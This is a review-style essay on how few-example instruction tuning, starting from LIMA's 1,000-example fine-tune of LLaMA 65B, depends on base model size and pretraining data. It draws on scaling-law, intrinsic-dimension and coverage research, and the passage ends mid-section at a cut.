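# How few-example alignment depends on base model size and pretraining data

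## What LIMA tested, and at which model sizes

Few-example alignment means turning a base language model into an instruction-following assistant with about a thousand examples or fewer. It became widely known in May 2023, when *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described a 65-billion-parameter model that handled everyday requests well after fine-tuning on 1,000 prompt-response pairs. Other instruction datasets of the time contained tens of thousands to several million examples. *LIMA* only weakly supports the rule many readers drew from it, that large models need few examples and small models need many. The rule may be right, but the paper's experiments on data quantity used a model about a tenth the size of the 65-billion-parameter one.

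### Base models, fine-tuning and the superficial alignment hypothesis

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text before it. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Developers state a model's size by counting them, so "7B" means seven billion. In pretraining, the long initial stage, the developer feeds the network a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

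$$L = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The loss falls as the model puts more probability on the token that really comes next.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text. If asked how to boil an egg, it may explain, or it may produce four more cookery questions, since questions on web pages often appear in lists. Supervised fine-tuning is further training on prompts paired with the responses the developer wants, usually with the same loss as pretraining, computed over the response tokens. In 2023 several leading developers followed it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, but Zhou and colleagues left that stage out.

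LIMA tested a conjecture it called the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that a model gains nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which of the formats it has already seen to use when answering people. If this is true, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

LIMA's hypothesis does not include model size. The closest condition is in the paper's introduction, which limits the claim to "a strong pretrained language model". That wording does not single out size, since a model can be strong because it has many parameters, was trained for a long time, or was trained on unusually suitable text.

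### The thousand examples

Three quarters of the training set came from websites where people answer questions or write in response to prompts, and the researchers wrote or lightly edited the rest.

| Source | Examples | Average response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
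| Super-Natural Instructions (an existing task collection) | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

The whole set contains roughly 750,000 tokens, nearly half of them from the long wikiHow articles. Zhou and colleagues took high-scoring questions from Stack Exchange and kept the top answer only if it had a score of at least 10, was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, avoided the first person and did not refer to other answers. They used each wikiHow article's title as the prompt and its body as the response, changing "This article" to "The following answer". They kept to one tone in the 200 answers they wrote themselves, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Thirteen of the training prompts were toxic or malicious, and the responses written for these refuse in part or in full.

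*LIMA* started from LLaMA 65B, the largest of four base models that Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) had described earlier that year in *LLaMA*. Fine-tuning ran for 15 epochs, or passes over the data, a setting that *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) later adopted for a model trained on historical text. With 32 examples per batch, this came to about 470 parameter updates. As training went on, the model got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange text while its answers got better, so the usual signal for when to stop was useless. The team instead chose a checkpoint by hand, between the fifth and tenth epochs, by looking at answers to 50 development prompts.

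### Results at 65 billion parameters

For the main evaluation, Zhou and colleagues wrote or collected 300 test prompts and generated one response to each from LIMA and from five other systems. They then asked crowd workers which of two responses was better, or whether neither was significantly better. In the headline result, workers judged LIMA's response equal or preferable to GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

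That figure adds two outcomes together. *MetaAI*, a critical blog post with the subtitle "less is less for alignment", separates them, and the split for all five comparisons looks like this:

| Compared with | LIMA preferred | Neither clearly better | Other system preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
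| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

Judges preferred GPT-4 about three times as often as LIMA. That is still a respectable result for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, compared with a commercial product of April 2023.

The Alpaca row is the most informative one about data. Zhou and colleagues made Alpaca 65B by fine-tuning the same LLaMA 65B on 52,000 machine-generated examples, so the two models have the same size and pretraining. LIMA used 52 times less fine-tuning data and won twice as often as it lost. The comparison shows that careful examples can beat a much larger number of careless ones, but it cannot show how model size affects the result.

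The researchers also read 50 of LIMA's responses. They rated 50% as excellent and found that 12% failed to meet the prompt's requirements. Of the 50 prompts, 43 resembled some training example in format. The researchers combined the other seven with 13 new prompts that also had no training example in a similar format. Across these 20, 45% of responses were excellent and 20% failed, which is slightly worse, but the sample is very small. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

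Two small additions to the training data had large effects. The original 1,000 examples were all single exchanges, and in 6 of 10 live test conversations LIMA failed to follow the prompt within three turns. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues (10 of their own and 20 edited from Stack Exchange comment threads) and fine-tuned again from the base model. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. After they added six examples with explicit formatting requirements, such as a product page with named sections, the model could also write a marketing plan to a given outline, though no training example was a marketing plan.

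These results are the paper's best evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to converse, so the model must largely have had the ability already. But LIMA reports both additions only for the 65B model, so it doesn't show whether 30 dialogues would help a 7B model as much.

*MetaAI* also objects that the evaluation included no standard benchmarks, only human or GPT-4 preference. One commenter replied that benchmarks have problems too, such as test questions leaking into training data, and that human judgment is generally the better guide. Both have a point, and later work shows that the two kinds of measure can disagree widely. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 worked problems from GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics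 dataset. The LIMA-tuned model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics-tuned one 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging with LIMA's own comparison prompt, preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers 84.4% of the time. The judge was rewarding the style of a helpful assistant, which a thousand examples teach well even to an 8B model.

### What the 7B model showed

Zhou and colleagues built LIMA at 65B but used LLaMA 7B to study why so few examples worked. They do not give a reason for the switch, though cost is the obvious guess. They sampled five responses per test prompt and had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) grade each for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6.

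LIMA tested diversity by comparing 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples, whose questions vary widely, with 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. Stack Exchange gave clearly higher scores, though the researchers acknowledge that the two sites differ in more than diversity. LIMA tested quality by comparing filtered with unfiltered Stack Exchange data, again with 2,000 examples each, and the filtered set scored half a point higher.

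The quantity test bears most directly on the popular rule that small models need many examples. The team fine-tuned the 7B model, the smallest LLaMA, on increasingly large samples of filtered Stack Exchange data, doubling the size each time up to a 16-fold increase. The scores stayed flat, which counts against the rule. This is the paper's only test of how answer quality changes with the number of examples.

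One limit of the curve is that all the extra data came from one website, so quantity grew without much new variety. Zhou and colleagues themselves conclude that returns depend on diversity and quality together. A 6-point helpfulness score from GPT-3.5 is also coarse, and it may have missed accuracy gains like those Raghavendra and colleagues later measured. The plateau also covers a range of large datasets, so it doesn't show what happens with smaller ones.

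LIMA's only direct evidence that a smaller model benefits from more examples is a footnote. In it, Zhou and colleagues write that preliminary experiments showed 1,000 examples could tune the 7B model, but that "using at least 2,000 examples improved stability in this setting". Taken at face value, this means twice as many examples for a model roughly a tenth the size of the main one. The footnote gives no scores and does not define stability.

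Batch size is another possible explanation. LIMA used batches of 64 examples for the smaller models and 32 for the 65B model. With 1,000 examples, the 7B model therefore received about 16 updates per epoch, while the 65B model received about 31. Doubling the 7B model's training set to 2,000 examples also raised its updates to about 31 per epoch, so it may have needed more updates rather than more examples. The paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but training the 7B model on 1,000 examples in batches of 32 would have been a simple check.

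The researchers mention a 30B model only to say that the odd relation between prediction error and answer quality also held at 7B and 30B. They publish no comparison of answer quality across the sizes. They also don't show results for the 65B model trained on 250 or 500 curated examples, so we know that 1,000 were enough for it but not whether far fewer would have been.

LIMA does not include an experiment that trains models of several sizes on the same series of datasets. It shows that 1,000 examples can be enough at 65B and that extra examples of one kind did little at 7B. It does not show that small models need far more data.

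### Performance level and data requirement

One problem with the popular rule is that it combines separate claims about performance level and data requirement. If $P(M, D)$ is the score of base model $M$ after fine-tuning on $D$ examples, the performance level is $P(M, D)$ at a given $D$, such as 1,000 examples. The data requirement is the smallest $D$ at which $P(M, D)$ reaches a stated target. A larger model may have a higher performance level without a lower data requirement.

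A claim about how much data a model needs means little unless it specifies a target. Suppose a small model improves from 40 points to 60 over its first 1,000 examples and then stops improving, while a large one improves from 65 to 85 over the same 1,000 and also stops. The large model is well ahead after any equal amount of data, but both models need 1,000 examples to reach their own ceilings. If the target is 70 points for both, the large model reaches it early and the small one never does. The same curves can therefore be correctly described as showing that small models need vastly more examples or that size makes no difference, depending on which target is used.

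The LLaMA models performed differently even before fine-tuning. Touvron and colleagues found that the 7B base model solved 11.0% of GSM8K problems and the 65B model solved 50.9%. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the models scored 50.0% and 68.2% without any worked examples in the prompt. An assistant made from the 65B model would probably give better answers even if both models learned the assistant's format equally fast. If someone tried LIMA's recipe on a small model and got disappointing results, this gap alone may explain them.

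Results from Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that the same model needs far more examples to become accurate than to learn a style. With Llama-3 8B, formatting errors on mathematics and multi-step questions had mostly gone after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew into the thousands. They read the superficial alignment hypothesis as implying that a small number of examples should bring a model to its best performance on a task, and they call it, at best, an over-simplification.

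Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace much of this dispute to loose wording, and note that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had read the hypothesis in the same way as Raghavendra's team. Their remedy is to build the target into the definition. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

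$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This measures the data requirement in bits instead of examples, as the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program might contain a compressed set of fine-tuning examples, a small package of changed weights, or just a prompt. The hypothesis is then that, with a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

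They estimated these lengths for three base models: SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, each reached its own best score with a program only slightly longer than $10^7$ bits, about 1.25 megabytes, so the required length seems to barely change with model size. But on GSM8K, a mathematics test, Olmo3 7B reached its best score with about $5 \times 10^6$ bits, whereas SmolLM3 3B levelled off at about $5 \times 10^{10}$, roughly what it takes to store every weight of a model that size.

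The mathematics result does not isolate the effect of having 3 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. The estimates are upper bounds, since a shorter program may exist that nobody has found, and the two models come from different developers who trained them on different data. Most comparisons between a "small" and a "large" model have the same problem. At least three things could make a base model easier to align with few examples: the number of parameters, the length of pretraining, and the pretraining mixture, especially how much of it resembles an assistant answering a request. LLaMA 65B has more parameters than LLaMA 7B and trained on more tokens (1.4 trillion against 1.0 trillion), but both used the same pretraining mixture, which included Stack Exchange, the largest single source of LIMA's examples.

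## How pretraining can stand in for fine-tuning examples

A base model that already knows part of a task should need fewer examples to learn the rest. Researchers have measured this in two main ways. One expresses what pretraining taught as an amount of fine-tuning data, and the other counts how many independent adjustments fine-tuning has to make to a model's weights. Both give reason to expect that larger models need fewer examples, and at least as much reason to expect the same of models whose pretraining text suits the task. Most of the measurements come from code, short-answer tasks and classification, so applying them to chat assistants is an extrapolation.

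### Effective data transferred

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much fine-tuning data pretraining can replace. They trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models started from random weights, some had been pretrained on English text, and others had been pretrained on an equal mix of English and code in other programming languages. For each fine-tuned model, the team calculated how much Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. Subtracting the fine-tuning data from that amount gives the effective data transferred, $D_T$. For a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, $D_T$ was about 1,000 times the size of the fine-tuning set.

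When fine-tuning data was scarce, a power law described the results well:

$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the size of the fine-tuning set in characters and $N$ is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position. The fitted constants were:

| Pretraining mixture | $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
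| Half English text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

LIMA's main experiments use LLaMA models with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, so $N$ is about 9.3 times as large for the bigger model. Since $9.3^{0.38} \approx 2.3$, that model would get about 2.3 times as much effective data from pretraining.

This does not mean that the larger model needs 2.3 times fewer examples. Fine-tuning data enters the formula with an even smaller exponent than size does, so doubling the fine-tuning set raises $D_T$ by only about 13%. To give a 7B model the same $D_T$ as a 65B model, the fine-tuning set would have to grow by a factor of $9.3^{0.38/0.18}$, which is about 110. Hernandez and colleagues make the same point in round numbers: ten times the parameters are worth about a hundred times the fine-tuning data. (Equal $D_T$ means roughly equal loss only where data, and not size, limits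 a model trained from scratch. That was the case for their small datasets.)

Model size may not be the main influence on how many examples a model needs, although the factor of 110 seems to strongly support the rule that small models need many. Based on the same table, with a fine-tuning set of 3 million characters (about the size of LIMA's if a token averages four characters), replacing half of the English pretraining data with non-Python code multiplies $D_T$ by about 3.2. Getting the same gain from size alone would take about 20 times as many parameters.

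Pretraining text that closely resembles the target data seems to have an even larger effect. To check whether stray Python in the English pretraining text explained the transfer, the team added Python amounting to 0.3% of the total. The effective amount of Python data rose 4.5-fold, a result that largely ruled out stray Python as the explanation. It also suggests that, for few-example alignment, a tiny share of target-like text in pretraining can help more than increasing model size from 7B to 65B.

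None of these numbers is a very reliable guide to LIMA. The team described even applying its results to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, as an extrapolation of two orders of magnitude, which implies that its largest models had around one or two billion. It fine-tuned them on plain Python files rather than prompts paired with responses, and measured only loss. It also did little to tune the training settings for small datasets, some of which ran out before the learning rate had finished warming up.

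Even the sign of the exponent on size can change. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) fits the same kind of law to models that read heart traces and finds a negative exponent on all six tasks tested, meaning that pretraining saved relatively more data for smaller models. I don't expect the negative sign to carry over to language, because heart traces are very different from conversation and the evidence from language suggests a positive exponent. But the value of 0.38 does need to be measured again for a new kind of target.

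Another fitted law puts a limit on how far pretraining can substitute for examples. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned 15 checkpoints from the pretraining of a single 2.8-billion-parameter model and fitted

$$L(p,f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

where $p$ is the number of pretraining steps and $f$ the amount of fine-tuning data. The constant $G$, which Barnett calls the transfer gap, is what remains in the brackets after unlimited pretraining on the same mixture. It was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for an invented encyclopedia about a fictional world. By the last checkpoint the pretraining term $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ had fallen to about 0.05 for the encyclopedia, so almost nothing was left to gain from more of the same text. The model still needed either examples or a different mixture.

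*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies effective data transferred to supervised fine-tuning. It uses a power law to estimate how much examples from other domains in a fine-tuning mix help the domain of interest. This transfer is between parts of the fine-tuning set, so the paper doesn't supply the missing exponent on model size for instruction data.

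### The rectified scaling law

The law for transferred data describes datasets of 100,000 tokens or more. In *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied dataset sizes relevant to few-example alignment. They fine-tuned 30 models of up to about 7 billion parameters on datasets of 200 to 1,638,400 examples, each twice the size of the last.

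The usual power law for loss against data, in its simplest form, is

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $D$ is the number of examples, $E$ is the loss that remains with unlimited data, $B$ sets how far above that floor the curve starts, and $\beta$ sets how fast it falls. For a pretrained model this is wrong at the low end. It implies infinite loss at zero examples, when a base model already predicts responses fairly well. It also implies that, plotted on logarithmic axes, the curve is steepest at the start. The measured curves were shallow at first and then steepened, and Lin and colleagues call the shallow stretch the pre-power phase.

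Their correction is to credit the model with some data before fine-tuning begins:

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

The new constant $D_l$ is the pre-learned data size. With zero examples, the loss is now finite and equals $B/D_l + E$. While $D^{\beta}$ is small compared with $D_l$, new examples change the sum very little, so the loss falls slowly. Once $D^{\beta}$ is much larger than $D_l$, the loss follows the ordinary power law again.

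To find the data requirement for a target loss $L^*$, rearrange:

$$D_l + D^{\beta} = \frac{B}{L^* - E} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D = \left(\frac{B}{L^* - E} - D_l\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $D_l$ is at least as large as $B/(L^*-E)$, the model meets the target with no fine-tuning at all. Below that point, differences in $D_l$ can change the requirement a great deal. The numbers in this table are invented, with $\beta = 0.5$ throughout:

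| Invented model | $D_l$ | $B/(L^*-E)$ | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 100 | $(100-20)^2 = 6{,}400$ |
| More learned in pretraining | 70 | 100 | $(100-70)^2 = 900$ |
| Lower final loss | 20 | 50 | $(50-20)^2 = 900$ |

Raising $D_l$ from 20 to 70 cuts the requirement to about a seventh. (Despite its name, $D_l$ isn't a count of examples, because the formula adds it to $D^{\beta}$ and not to $D$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a value of 20 is equivalent to 400 examples and a value of 70 to 4,900.)

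The model in the last row also needs 900 examples, but for a different reason. It has learned no more about the task than the starting model, but its floor $E$ is lower, so the target is easier for it to reach. This is how the formula distinguishes performance level from data requirement.

The formula also does not specify where $D_l$ comes from. Lin and colleagues suggest that it depends on a model's expressive power, the size of its pretraining corpus and the difficulty of the task. A model with more parameters could have a high $D_l$ because it extracted more from the same text, while a smaller one could have the same $D_l$ because its corpus contained thousands of question-and-answer pages. Both would produce the same fine-tuning curve, so telling the causes apart requires an experiment that varies model size while keeping the corpus fixed, or the reverse.

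Lin and colleagues' observation that stronger models left the shallow phase sooner also suggests that $D_l$ is an incomplete measure of a model's head start. In the formula, the curve stops steepening where $D^{\beta} = \sqrt{D_l^2 + B D_l/E}$, and raising $D_l$ alone moves that point towards larger datasets. Strong and weak models must therefore also differ in $B$, $E$ or $\beta$, and these differences probably account for some of what looks like pre-learned data.

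### What the fits on instruction data show

One of the three fine-tuning datasets was FLAN, a large collection of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. On FLAN, the new law fitted the results of weak models much better than the old one did. For the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the typical error was 0.070 with the old law and 0.0075 with the new one. For OPT-6.7B, the largest model in the study, the two laws fitted equally well (0.0026 and 0.0025) because its curve had almost no shallow phase.

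Lin and colleagues give the losses for every model and dataset size, but not the fitted values of $D_l$. The most useful comparison is between GPT-2 and LaMini-GPT, which is GPT-2 after further training on 2.58 million instruction examples. The table also includes a Cerebras-GPT model and one from Meta's OPT family, both similar in size to the largest GPT-2.

| Model | No FLAN examples | 200 | 800 | 51,200 | 1,638,400 |
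|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 4.857 | 4.386 | 4.191 | 2.988 | 1.791 |
| LaMini-GPT 124M | 4.891 | 4.248 | 4.087 | 2.916 | 1.743 |
| GPT-2 774M | 4.165 | 3.525 | 3.412 | 2.543 | 1.601 |
| LaMini-GPT 774M | 4.215 | 3.497 | 3.361 | 2.529 | 1.559 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 3.929 | 3.306 | 3.169 | 2.451 | 1.555 |
| LaMini-GPT 1.5B | 4.046 | 3.293 | 3.202 | 2.446 | 1.530 |
| Cerebras-GPT 1.3B | 3.388 | 2.791 | 2.646 | 2.131 | 1.683 |
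| OPT 1.3B | 3.022 | 2.447 | 2.317 | 1.902 | 1.513 |

At 124 million parameters, earlier instruction tuning roughly halved the number of examples needed. LaMini-GPT reached a loss of 4.188 with 400 FLAN examples, while GPT-2 needed 800 to reach 4.191. The advantage was smaller at 774 million parameters and had nearly disappeared at 1.5 billion, where LaMini-GPT did slightly worse than GPT-2 with 800 examples.

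This effect is weaker than one might expect from 2.58 million instruction examples. The larger GPT-2 may have already learned most of what those examples teach. I find it at least as plausible that they were the wrong kind of instructions. FLAN's answers average 12 tokens, and many are a single word or number, such as "Yes" to a question about whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained to answer in another style would have to unlearn that style. Consistent with this, LaMini-GPT had a slightly higher loss than GPT-2 at all three sizes before it saw any FLAN examples. If the second explanation is right, instruction data adds to $D_l$ only to the extent that it resembles the responses the developer wants.

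Size had a much bigger effect within the GPT-2 family, whose models all learned from the same 40 gigabytes of web text. The 1.5B model reached a loss of 3.306 with 200 examples, and the 124M model needed almost 25,600 to match it. A 12-fold increase in parameters therefore cut the data needed by a factor of over 100, which is surprisingly close to the ratio for Python. The advantage shrank as the datasets grew. The 124M model needed only about three times as many examples to match the loss the 1.5B model reached with 409,600. With the corpus held fixed, a larger model needed far fewer examples to reach a given loss, which is good evidence for part of the popular rule.

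OPT and GPT-2 show an even larger effect at nearly equal size. OPT 1.3B reached 2.447 with 200 examples, while GPT-2 1.5B needed 51,200 examples, or 256 times as many, to reach 2.451. OPT's pretraining data was about 800 gigabytes of text, including books, news, Reddit conversations and a broad research corpus called the Pile. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the amount of text from that of its kind, and the models differ in other ways, but it shows that a model can need few examples without having a high parameter count. After 1.6 million examples the two models scored almost the same, so the difference in pretraining mattered mostly when examples were few.

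Larger models did not always finish ahead of smaller ones. OPT-6.7B was far ahead of a 354-million-parameter GPT-2 after 200 examples (2.021 against 3.782, where lower is better), but it was behind after 1,638,400 (1.697 against 1.610), even though it needed fewer examples to reach most performance targets. Hernandez and colleagues had seen pretraining hold models back on very large datasets, an effect they called ossification, but they saw it in small models, so the cause here may be more ordinary, such as the training settings. The reversal matters little for a thousand examples, but it makes size less reliable as a general guide. Across all 30 models, the correlation between size and final performance on FLAN was slightly negative.

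A newer experiment tests the effect of model size more cleanly, but over a narrower range. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples of two business tasks. The larger models had lower loss throughout. Tripling the data cut the loss by about 20% on one task and about 8% on the other, regardless of model size. If the larger models' advantage came mainly from a higher $D_l$, with the other constants equal, their loss should have fallen by a smaller fraction. The similar reductions look more like a difference in performance level.

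I would not generalize too far from this result. The largest model was only three and a half times the size of the smallest, and the curves begin at five times the size of LIMA's dataset, where much of the head start from pretraining may already be gone. As in LIMA's own 7B experiment, how much extra examples helped depended heavily on which examples they were.

These results also all measure loss, which is an imperfect guide to an assistant's quality. O'Neill and colleagues found that lower loss went with answers that were judged better when they held the model, dataset and method fixed, but that loss did not reliably rank models from different families. This weakens the OPT comparison more than the comparisons within GPT-2.

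### Intrinsic dimension

The accounts so far measure the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, instead measured how much of the model fine-tuning has to change. They wanted to know how a few thousand labelled examples can tune hundreds of millions of parameters without the model memorising the examples.

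Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust each of a model's $D$ parameters independently. (In this subsection $D$ counts parameters, not examples.) The team froze the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and allowed changes only along $d$ randomly chosen directions:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(\theta_d)$$

Here $\theta_d$ is a list of $d$ trainable numbers, and $P$ is a fixed random projection that spreads them over all $D$ weights. The estimate of the task's intrinsic dimension for that model is $d_{90}$, the smallest $d$ found at which the model reached 90% of its full fine-tuning score. This is an upper bound, because well-chosen directions would presumably reach the same score with fewer trainable numbers than random ones.

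The estimates were very low. The table shows results for BERT and RoBERTa, two older model families that learn by filling in missing words, on two tasks that involve judging whether two sentences or two questions mean the same thing. These results come from a version of the method that also learns how strongly to adjust each layer.

| Model | $d_{90}$, sentence pairs (about 3,700 training examples) | $d_{90}$, question pairs (about 363,000) |
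|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

Within each family, the larger model needed fewer free directions. Aghajanyan and colleagues found the same trend on the sentence-pair task across a wide set of published models, including BART, T5 and XLNet. But the smaller RoBERTa-Base needed fewer directions than BERT-Large on both tasks, so here too better pretraining could outweigh size. The team also pretrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured it every 10,000 updates. The number of directions it needed fell steadily on six tasks, though its size stayed the same and it never saw the tasks' training data during pretraining.

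The researchers acknowledge that they could not afford to train one kind of model at many sizes on the same data, so they relied on released models with different pretraining. They argue that the trend is strong enough to hold despite those differences, and that no pretraining method seemed to overcome the limits set by parameter count. That may be right for the models of 2020, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

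A bound on the error connects free directions to examples. If $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_0$ is a classifier's error on $m$ training examples and $\mathcal{L}_0$ its error on new ones, then with high probability

$$\mathcal{L}_0 \le \hat{\mathcal{L}}_0 + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\right)$$

The guarantee depends on $d/m$, not on the full parameter count, so if $d$ falls by a factor of eight, as it does from BERT-Base to RoBERTa-Large on sentence pairs, an eighth of the examples gives the same guarantee. This is probably the neatest argument for why a large model might need less data. But it gives only an upper limit on the error, and the proof covers only models trained within the restricted set of directions. Aghajanyan and colleagues leave open whether ordinary fine-tuning behaves the same way.

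The account explains less about chat. The team's tasks were classification problems with one right label, and $d_{90}$ compares each model with its own full fine-tuning, so a model can have a low $d_{90}$ and still score poorly. The team also did not vary the number of training examples to see how many each model needed. Most importantly, a low dimension does not explain why the assistant's manner is among the things a model can adopt with little fine-tuning. The cause could be the model's size or the many forum answers in its pretraining data. The team describe $d$ as a minimal description length, the space needed to specify the task given the model, which makes it a forerunner of the bit counts of Vergara-Browne and colleagues.

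*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on current generative models. Training just 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters, in absolute terms, to come within 5% of their best performance. This matches the 2020 trend, in one model family and on a task that requires written reasoning.

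However, the result depended on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers it produces itself. With supervised fine-tuning, the method LIMA used, training 13 parameters gave 83%, and matching reinforcement learning took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained on written demonstrations has to learn all their details, relevant or not, while a reward signals only what is relevant. If so, the trend with size may be much weaker for supervised examples.

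Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as LLaMA models to reach the same performance. They mention architecture and pretraining as possible reasons, including the suspicion that Qwen had seen similar problems before. All the tasks were mathematical and nearly all the starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about turning a base model into an assistant.

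### Loss and the probability of good answers

A more theoretical paper questions whether loss is the right quantity for these laws in the first place. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that later training depends on coverage, meaning whether a pretrained model gives enough probability to good responses. If $\pi$ is the distribution of responses in the data and $\hat\pi$ is the model, they define

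$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ drawn from $\pi$. This is the share of responses that the model makes at least $N$ times too unlikely, so lower is better. Someone who samples about $N$ answers from the model and keeps the best will tend to miss those responses.

Average loss can hide such gaps because a model may get better at predicting common text while good answers to some prompts become rarer. In a graph-reasoning experiment, Chen and colleagues saw coverage get worse during training while average loss kept improving. Loss and answer quality also moved in opposite directions during LIMA's training, where predictions on held-out text got worse but answers got better.

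The theory covers choosing the best of several samples and, less completely, reinforcement learning. It does not give the number of supervised examples needed, but it offers a more concrete idea of what an assistant might gain from pretraining. A base model that already has a reasonable probability of producing helpful, well-formed answers has less to learn than one that almost never produces them. Chen and colleagues think good coverage is unlikely unless the pretraining data covers the task. On that view, a larger network can learn its corpus more faithfully, but it still depends on the corpus for examples of how to answer.

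## Small and large models tuned on the same few examples

Since 2021, several teams have tested the popular rule directly by fine-tuning models of different sizes on the same sets of examples and tracking how each one improves. The larger model almost always ends up performing better. There is much less evidence that it needs fewer examples to reach its own best performance, and the cleanest comparison at 7B and 13B shows little difference in how many each model needs.

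### FLAN and the imitation of ChatGPT

The best-known early result suggests that tuning can harm small models, which is a worse problem than needing more data. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced the instruction data now known as FLAN and fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on it. To test the effect of size, they tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on about 40 tasks, then tested them on kinds of task they had left out, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Tuning clearly helped the two largest models but made the other three worse.

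Wei and colleagues suggest that the tuning tasks used up all of a small model's capacity, while a large model had room left to learn to follow instructions in general. An experiment in *Maybe Only 0.5% Data Is Needed* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) fits this explanation. Training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a broad mix of tasks raised its accuracy on sentence-inference questions from 39% to 54%, but training it on inference questions alone raised its accuracy to 63%, so the other tasks seem to have limited the improvement.

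If crowding is the right explanation, a small model does not need more of the same data and might do better with less. FLAN therefore provides little evidence about data requirements. It also provides little evidence about few-example alignment, because its tuning run processed about 246 million tokens, roughly 20 times as many as LIMA's 15 passes over 1,000 examples.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) varied data and model size separately. They fine-tuned GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Ratings levelled off quickly with more data but rose with base model size.

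This is a difference in performance level. Part of it may not come from size at all, because the step from 1.5B to 7B is also a step from GPT-2 to the much better pretrained LLaMA. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge that they use size as a stand-in for the general quality of a base model. The comparison between LLaMA 7B and 13B is cleaner, and they report it for Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge:

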